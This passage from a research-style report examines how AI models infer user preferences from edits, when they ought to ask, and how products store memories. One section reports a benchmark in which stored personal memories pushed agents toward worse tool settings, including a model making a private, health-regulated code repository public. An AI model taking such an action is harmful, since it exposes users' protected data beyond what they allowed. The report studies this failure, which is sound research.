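Here u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest equivalent, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ sets how much effort matters. A push straight down efficiently brings the cup closer to the table, so β̂ is high. A strong sideways push that happens to lower the cup a little gives a low β̂, because the person used much more force than that change required. The robot then multiplies its usual update by the probability that a known feature explains the push.

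An assistant could do something similar with text, using edit distance to measure effort. Suppose it tracks only preferences about length, and the manager moves the order number to the top of an email and rewrites the sentences around it. The edit distance is 20 tokens, but the email is only one token shorter. Deleting a single token would have shortened it as much, so a wish for shorter emails poorly explains the edit, and the assistant should learn little from it.

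In the main study, another 12 people corrected the robot's height above the table or the tilt of its cup. Estimating β led to significantly lower regret than fixing it when the robot had no feature for what they were correcting, but there was no significant difference when it did. Participants also reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated β, although they rated the two versions about equally on whether the robot completed the task and understood what they wanted. Without the feature, the robot avoided learning a wrong preference but still didn't learn the right one, so a person would have to make the same correction next time.

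One of the approach's three weaknesses for writing is that a known feature may happen to change along with one the learner's model lacks. Some people who moved the cup away from their bodies also moved it away from the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that the laptop was the reason. The manager's original deletion would lead a length-based assistant to the same mistake. Deleting eight tokens is the most efficient way to make an email eight tokens shorter, so the assistant would be fully confident that the manager wanted shorter emails, even if the manager only disliked pleasantries.

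A learner with many possible explanations is also less likely to detect that the right one is missing. Bobu and colleagues warn that in a rich enough set of hypotheses, at least one will nearly always fit a single observation. A language model can write an explanation for almost any edit, so a developer should not be much more confident in an explanation until it has predicted further edits.

The researchers also had to calibrate the robot first, using corrections from a different group of 12 people. They had told these people what to correct, so they knew which corrections the robot's features could explain. An email assistant would need comparable data, but users rarely explain their edits.

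### When new evidence disagrees with a preference

Suppose the manager deletes a pleasantry from a message to a supplier, then leaves one in a message to a client. The learner could discard the preference against pleasantries, become less confident in it, or narrow it to suppliers. Narrowing would be right if the preference depends on context, but not all the rules make narrowing easy.

PROSE could easily discard the preference "no opening pleasantries". If a supplier email scores 2 for it and a client email scores −2, the average is 0, below all the thresholds the researchers used. With two supplier emails and one client email, the average is 0.67, so the assistant might keep the preference and apply it to clients as well. PROSE scores only texts from similar tasks, which would prevent both errors if its search treated supplier and client emails as different, but not if it grouped all business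 emails together.

CineAssist stores a context with every choice, so it could keep separate records for suppliers and clients. PREFINE could revise "dislikes pleasantries" to "is brisk with suppliers", which fits both emails. To do so, the model would have to identify the recipient as the relevant difference, though the emails may also differ in length, subject and time of day.

*Promptile* (2026) describes a more cautious response. The tool stores pieces of a user's past prompts and offers them for reuse. If the user often rejects or removes a piece in one kind of situation, Promptile lowers its priority in similar cases rather than deleting it. After the client email, an assistant using this approach would be less likely to omit a pleasantry for other clients but would still omit it for suppliers.

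Removing a preference is also less risky if the system keeps the evidence behind it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping enough information to recover from a premature update or deletion. PREFINE overwrites its memory, which holds only about 26 tokens, but it checks each preference description against the full record, so a discarded preference can return. CineAssist keeps retired preferences out of its suggestions, but He and colleagues describe no way to reactivate them.

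### Repetition takes too long for rare tasks

Waiting for several matching edits works well when the user often does the same kind of task. Suppose an assistant drops a pleasantry after the user has deleted it three times, and the user deletes unwanted ones nine times in ten. The assistant will need 3.3 messages on average to reach three deletions. That takes less than a week if the user writes to a supplier every working day, but more than three years if the message is an annual appraisal letter.

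The number of unwanted sentences is the same in both cases, but the person writing appraisals may change jobs before the assistant learns anything. If the assistant also gives less weight to older edits, as it must to allow for changing preferences, the first deletion may count for little by the time the third arrives. Defining contexts more narrowly lengthens the delay. CineAssist's requirement that aims and images be similar helps prevent preferences from being applied too broadly, but it also gives each preference fewer chances to recur.

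A learner that waits for a fixed number of repetitions ignores the evidence in the first edit, which can be enough to act on in one context but not in another. In the worked example, a lasting or context-specific preference had a combined probability of 0.82 after one deletion. Either would justify leaving the pleasantry out of the next supplier email, so the assistant should omit it unless wrongly omitting it is more than 4.5 times as bad as wrongly including it. In a client email, only a lasting preference would justify leaving it out, and the probability of that is 0.34. The assistant should then keep the pleasantry unless wrongly including it is at least about twice as bad as wrongly omitting it.

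A learner can reflect this by adjusting its beliefs gradually. *Jev-DLC* (2026) presents a method for learning from corrections to a system's decisions, in which every correction changes a running count. For each kind of option, the method calculates

(n + α) / (N + αK),

where n is the number of times the user has favoured that kind, N is the total for all kinds, K is the number of kinds currently available and α is a constant that keeps early results from being too extreme. The logarithm of this share then raises or lowers the option's score. With α at 1 and two options, the share for leaving out the pleasantry would be 0.5 before any edits, 0.67 after one deletion and 0.75 after two. The first deletion has the largest effect, and there is no threshold to wait for.

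A learner can also pick up a rare preference sooner by looking for support in other tasks, as PREFINE does when it connects cheap restaurants with economy flights. Its results suggest that even one direct observation helps much more than related choices alone. With GPT-5, it scored 76.2 when the needed value had appeared once and 39.9 when it had never appeared. Related choices will help least with unusual habits. If the manager always ends a letter of condolence with a line from a particular poem, the supplier emails won't contain any evidence of that habit.

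### Successful learning removes the evidence

Once the assistant leaves out the pleasantry, the manager has nothing to delete, so the edits that were evidence of the preference stop whether or not the manager still has it. Bobu and colleagues describe the same effect in their robot, which changes course while the person is still pushing. The person feels the change and stops pushing.

A rule that requires continued repetition could discard a preference because the assistant had learned it, since the manager has nothing to delete once the assistant leaves the pleasantry out. If old evidence fades, the assistant will eventually put the pleasantry back, the manager will delete it again, and the cycle will start over. Counting every unchanged draft as support could prevent this, but an unchanged draft is much weaker evidence than a deletion.

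Suppose a manager who dislikes pleasantries always accepts a draft without one, while a manager who wants one types it in only one time in five and accepts the draft unchanged the other 80%. An unchanged draft is then 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as likely if the manager dislikes pleasantries as if the manager wants them. In the earlier example, a deletion was nine times as likely if the preference applied as if it did not, so about ten unchanged drafts provide as much evidence as that one deletion (1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3). Even ten thousand unchanged drafts would not show whether the manager dislikes pleasantries or simply doesn't care about them.

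People may leave a system's output alone for reasons other than approval. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform on which AI agents represent their users in group discussions. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the platform, only eight had ever revised one. Some of the other 83 may have been satisfied, while others may not have checked. The eight are hard to interpret too, because the platform can't distinguish users who were correcting the agent from users who had changed their minds.

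Several of the rules would need to change to avoid treating the assistant's choices as the user's. In PROSE, the user writes each text alone, so a missing pleasantry is the user's choice. If PROSE used edited drafts instead, every email in which the assistant had left out the pleasantry would appear to confirm that the user prefers to omit it. PREFINE could reinforce its own inferences in a similar way. If it books an economy seat because it has inferred that the user is thrifty, and the user accepts the booking, the booking joins the history as further evidence of thrift. Yoon and colleagues assembled the histories in advance, so their benchmark couldn't reveal this problem.

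The count in *Jev-DLC* includes cases where the user accepts the system's decision, which is reasonable when accepting is deliberate. But if a writing assistant treated every unchanged draft as an acceptance, one deletion followed by nine unchanged drafts would give a share of 11/12, or 0.92, the same as ten deletions. The robot avoids this error because it updates its beliefs only when someone pushes it, although it learns nothing from long periods when people are content.

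The simplest safeguard is to record who made each choice. If the log shows that the assistant omitted the pleasantry and the manager left the draft alone, the learner can give that email a small weight. It should give far more weight to a pleasantry that the manager types in. If a manager who dislikes pleasantries accidentally adds one in 1% of emails, and a manager who wants them adds one in 20%, an addition is 20 times as likely from the manager who wants them. A cautious rule such as SAGER's, which resists weakening a preference after one contradiction, would suit this case poorly.

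The assistant can also test the preference by including the pleasantry again in, say, one email in twenty. If the manager has started to want pleasantries and adds them to one email in five, the assistant will usually notice within a few emails anyway, so the tests add little. If the manager adds them to only one email in a hundred, the tests will reveal the change much sooner. But if the preference hasn't changed, the manager will have to delete an unwanted sentence from one email in twenty for as long as the tests continue.

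## When should a system ask instead of guessing?

Instead of waiting for more edits, an assistant that is unsure about a preference could ask the manager, "Should I leave out opening pleasantries from now on?" The answer might save weeks of observation, but the question interrupts someone who is trying to send an email.

### The choice for a single email

Suppose that applying a preference correctly gains 1 point, applying it where the manager doesn't want it costs 3, and asking costs 0.6 but always produces the right answer. Ignoring the preference, which here means leaving the pleasantry in, scores 0. The numbers are made up for illustration. If p is the probability that the preference applies to this email, the expected scores are:

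- Ignore: 0
- Apply: p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3
- Ask: p − 0.6

Asking scores p − 0.6 because the question always deducts 0.6 points, while the assistant gains one point only if the preference applies. Asking beats ignoring the preference when p is above 0.6 and beats applying it when p is below 0.8, so the assistant should ignore the preference below 0.6, ask between 0.6 and 0.8, and apply it above 0.8.

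At p = 0.7, for instance, the assistant's best expected score without asking is 0, since applying the preference would score −0.2 on average. Knowing the answer raises the expected score to 0.7. The difference is the *value of information*, and asking is worthwhile when it exceeds the score lost by asking.

After the manager's first deletion, in the email to Martin, the probability of a lasting preference was 0.34. If the next email goes to a client, the assistant should leave the pleasantry in without asking. If the manager deletes it again, the probability rises to 0.82, and the assistant should omit it from the next client email. Neither probability falls in the range where asking would help. For another email to a supplier, a context-specific preference counts too, so the probability is already 0.82 after the first deletion and the assistant doesn't need to ask.

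### One answer for several emails

The manager answers the question once, but the answer may apply to many emails. For n emails, asking scores np − 0.6, and applying the preference without asking scores n(4p − 3).

| Emails covered | Ask when p is between |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 and 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.30 and 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.12 and 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.03 and 0.99 |

If the manager will write to clients five more times, asking after the first deletion is worth 5 × 0.34 − 0.6 = 1.1 points. Even after the second deletion, with p at 0.82, asking once scores 3.5 over the next five emails, while applying the preference without asking scores 1.4.

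This comparison overstates the advantage of asking, because it assumes that the assistant learns nothing from the emails. The assistant could instead leave the pleasantry in the first client email and ask only if the manager deletes it. There is a 37% chance that the manager will do so, and the answer would then cover the other four emails. This plan scores about 1.0, almost as much as asking immediately, and spares the manager the question nearly two times in three. If a question lowered the score by more than about 0.76, waiting would be the better plan.

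### When a mistake costs more than an unwanted phrase

A penalty of 3 may be reasonable for a curt email to a client. But many assistants now also act for their users by calling *tools*, which are software functions whose settings the model chooses. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memories of a user's personal habits would change those settings. In one scenario, a memory that the user skims novels led a model to choose "quick" instead of "comprehensive" checks before merging a large product catalogue.

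The benchmark has 105 scenarios, three for each combination of five traits, such as impatience, and seven professional fields, such as finance. Each model chose settings under three conditions: no memories, five or six neutral memories, and a similar set of memories that reflected the trait but were irrelevant to the task. Across eight models, the share of critical settings with a worse value than the model chose without memories was 5% to 12% with neutral memories and 38% to 83% with memories reflecting the trait.

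These are worst-case figures, because the researchers had a language model revise the scenarios repeatedly to produce as much drift as possible. Some memories also shared words with the settings. When Dabas and colleagues swapped memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the original effect, but GPT-5.4 showed only 41%. The study doesn't show how often such errors happen in ordinary use.

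Some real tools have vulnerable settings of this kind. An automated scan flagged 608 of 6,062 publicly listed tools, and follow-up tests induced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools but only 3 of 50 others. In one case, the model made a private code repository public, which would have exposed code subject to US health-privacy rules.

One of the five traits, a liking for simplicity, tended to reduce record-keeping. A stored note that the manager "likes things brief" could plausibly do something similar, even though it began as a deleted sentence in an email.

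If the penalty for a mistake is L points instead of 3, the assistant should ask until p reaches 1 − 0.6/L. For a 30-point penalty, that threshold is 0.98, so two deletions would no longer be enough for the assistant to act without asking.

However, a rule for asking helps only if the assistant detects that it is relying on a preference. In these tests, the memories changed the settings without any explicit decision, and models that could ask for clarification rarely did. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories cut the share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories. A separate filter removed every misleading memory from the benchmark, but in 50 harder cases, where relevance was less obvious, it also discarded 39% of the memories the model needed.

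### Does an answer settle the matter?

The calculation assumed that the manager's answer is always right. *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of changing preferences and false memories, gives a rule for answers that may be wrong. It shows that if every wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, a system should ask only when its chance of guessing wrong exceeds the loss from asking plus the chance that the answer is wrong. The rule takes the chance of a wrong answer as given, so it isn't evidence of how accurate people's answers are.

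Even a few wrong answers make a large difference in the manager's case. If one answer in ten is wrong, whether the true answer is yes or no, asking about a single email scores 1.2p − 0.9, which does not beat both alternatives at any value of p. With five emails to cover, asking is worthwhile only when p is above 0.35, and p is just below that, at 0.34, after the first deletion. The assistant learns exactly as much from an answer this reliable as from seeing whether the manager deletes the pleasantry from one more client email, because deletions have the same error rate in the worked example.

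People may answer wrongly because they don't know what drives their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of email scenarios and asked which email they would rather have an AI system draft. The effort of writing the email predicted their choices best and urgency did not predict them at all, yet participants ranked urgency as the factor that had mattered most. A rule that predicted choices from these rankings was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 61.3% for a rule based on participants' behaviour and 58.9% for one that weighted the study's four factors equally.

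These differences are small, and participants ranked urgency only slightly ahead of effort. Saying whether you want a sentence you just deleted is also easier than explaining a series of choices. The timing of the question may matter too. Participants mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave right after a choice, but 66% of participants mentioned it in the final survey.

A correct answer may also cover less than the assistant thinks. If the manager is thinking about Martin's flood, "yes, leave it out" may refer only to today's email. *Vision* (2026), a proposal for assistants that control devices such as window blinds, separates questions about what someone usually wants from questions about the present situation. An assistant that doesn't know the manager's general preference should ask about suppliers or clients as a group. If it knows the general preference but isn't sure that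 preference suits a particular message, it should ask about that message.

People also tire of questions, or stop reading them closely. In a study of *PersonaMail* (2026), an email-writing tool, one participant answered its questions "very carefully" the first time, made only a quick check the second time, and trusted the system more by the third. The trust may have been justified, since the tool had been learning, but a quick confirmation is weaker evidence of what the user prefers than a considered answer.

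Users differ in how often they want to be asked, and they change their minds about it. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests whether assistants can learn these preferences from simulated users. In one example, the assistant texts someone without checking, and the user tells it to get approval for all outgoing messages. An assistant that had learned from this would be more willing to ask that user about messages to other people.

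### What happens when assistants ask

Recent experiments suggest that assistants can get good results with far fewer questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that compares asking with acting before it replies. A language model lists several things the user might want and estimates how likely each one is. It then simulates the user's answers to a possible question and estimates how much they would improve the result. The assistant asks only if the expected improvement is large enough to justify the question.

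The assistant was tested on cooking tasks with simulated users who had preferences such as non-dairy milk. With users it had not encountered before, it satisfied 49.5% of preferences, about as many as an assistant that always asked, while asking roughly one eleventh as many questions. When it also had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56%. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked five times as many questions. The benefit of the examples fits Bose and colleagues' finding that knowing what people usually want provides most of the gain from personalization.

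Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested ambiguous factual questions, in some cases letting the simulated user correct a wrong answer. When corrections were allowed, their assistant, using a small language model, asked less and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods needed more. The same reasoning applies to drafts, because the manager will read the email before sending it and can delete a pleasantry in a second. A question therefore has to be very useful to be better than a guess. Asking is much easier to justify before an action that the manager won't review.

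In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed some details from image descriptions and rewarded a language model for recovering them by asking questions. They studied both real and simulated users. With simulated users and the same number of questions, training raised the share of removed details that the model recovered in the final description from 28% to 78%. Without questions, the trained and untrained models both recovered about 14%, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

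In the human study, 76 people each tried to reproduce six images by describing them and answering questions. They could answer up to 15 questions per image but typically stopped after three.

| Average per image | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the whole exchange | 195 | 267 |

The trained model also produced images closer to the originals. It asked fewer but longer questions, and people gave longer answers, so the number of questions understates the effort involved. The participants also had the image in front of them, whereas a manager deciding whether pleasantries suit every client has nothing comparable to look at.

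Asking can also change how people treat the result. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people three prepared recommendations each for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations broke a stated requirement. For example, a plan might respect the user's wish to install the lock themselves but have it arrive after the deadline.

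| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Recommendations followed by a request based on taste | 19% | 11% |

The people who answered questions were more satisfied, and few found answering a burden. The drop in requests based on taste suggests that the answers improved the recommendations. But participants also checked less, especially in the parts of the plan that the questions had covered. They accepted 60% of recommendations with an error in one of those parts, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere.

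A similar effect would be a problem for an assistant that learns from edits. If it asks the manager about openings, the manager may read later ones less carefully, which would make an unchanged draft even weaker evidence of approval. Zheng and colleagues did not follow people across repeated drafts, so it is unclear whether the effect would last.

### How to put the question

The quickest question is "Only this time, or always?" The manager can answer it with one click while still remembering the reason for the edit. But it leaves out the most likely explanation of the first deletion, a context-specific preference (probability 0.48). A manager who is brisk only with suppliers might choose "always", and the assistant would then write curt emails to clients. Adding "for suppliers" as a third option would prevent this if the assistant has correctly guessed which feature of the context matters.

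A proposed rule, such as "Leave out opening pleasantries in emails to suppliers", takes longer to read but shows more of the assistant's reasoning. The manager could reject "Write shorter emails" before it affected any draft. The main risk is that people will approve any rule that sounds reasonable. CineAssist reduces this risk by asking for confirmation when a learned preference becomes relevant, so the user can judge it against the task at hand. This does interrupt the user more often.

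The assistant can also keep a visible list of what it has learned and leave the manager to correct it. In He and colleagues' interviews with ten video makers, participants wanted to inspect, change or reject learned preferences. This approach avoids interrupting the manager, but mistakes remain until someone reads the list. PersonaMail makes its list more useful by offering changes learned from earlier emails as one-click fixes. When participants reused what the tool had learned, they spent 8 minutes 55 seconds on an email, compared with 15 minutes 24 seconds using Google's Gemini. Some of the time saved came from growing familiarity with the tool.

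For small matters, the assistant can state its assumption instead of asking. *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces an OpenAI rule under which models should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. Under this rule, stating an assumption the user can correct may be better than asking a trivial question. In the manager's case, the assistant could add a note beside the draft: "I left out the opening pleasantry, as in your last email to Martin." The note alerts the manager to the omission in case it is wrong, and can otherwise be ignored.

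### What current products let users control

Official documentation describes how several widely used assistants store preferences and what users can do about them.

| Product | What it stores | How users can check it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | "Implied or stated" preferences | A list in personal settings | 28 days without use |
| Claude Code | Notes based on corrections and preferences | Text files that users can edit | Until the user or Claude edits or deletes them |
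| ChatGPT | Saved memories and details from past chats | A summary that users can correct | Saved memories last until the user deletes them, while details from chats can change |

GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026) lists communication and tone among the preferences that Copilot, mainly a coding assistant, can remember. When Copilot asks permission to save a memory, the prompt now states whether it will be a personal preference or a fact about a code repository, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026). Copilot is therefore proposing a rule and stating its scope. The scope shows who will see the memory and where Copilot will use it, but the two categories don't distinguish a preference that applies to suppliers from one that applies to clients.

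Copilot checks facts about a repository against the current code before using them. It has no equivalent test for preferences, and GitHub says only that Copilot "uses its best judgment" to confirm that a preference still applies. Copilot deletes unused entries after 28 days, but the timer may restart when it validates and uses one. It could therefore keep a mistaken preference indefinitely by continuing to apply it, but would delete a correct one about annual appraisal letters long before the next letter.

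Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, displays a message such as "Saved 2 memories" when it stores something. It decides what to save based on whether the information would be useful in a future conversation, and a correction could meet that test without reflecting a lasting preference. It keeps a separate folder of notes for each project, which limits how far a mistaken preference can spread.

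Removing a preference can take more than one step. OpenAI says that choosing "Don't mention this again" in ChatGPT makes the system refer to the information less often but doesn't delete its source. ChatGPT's memory summary may also omit some of what the system can draw on. Deleting a chat doesn't delete a memory saved from it, OpenAI says on another help page. According to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, asking the agent to forget a memory stored in the cloud only votes it down. To delete it permanently, the user has to open the settings on GitHub.
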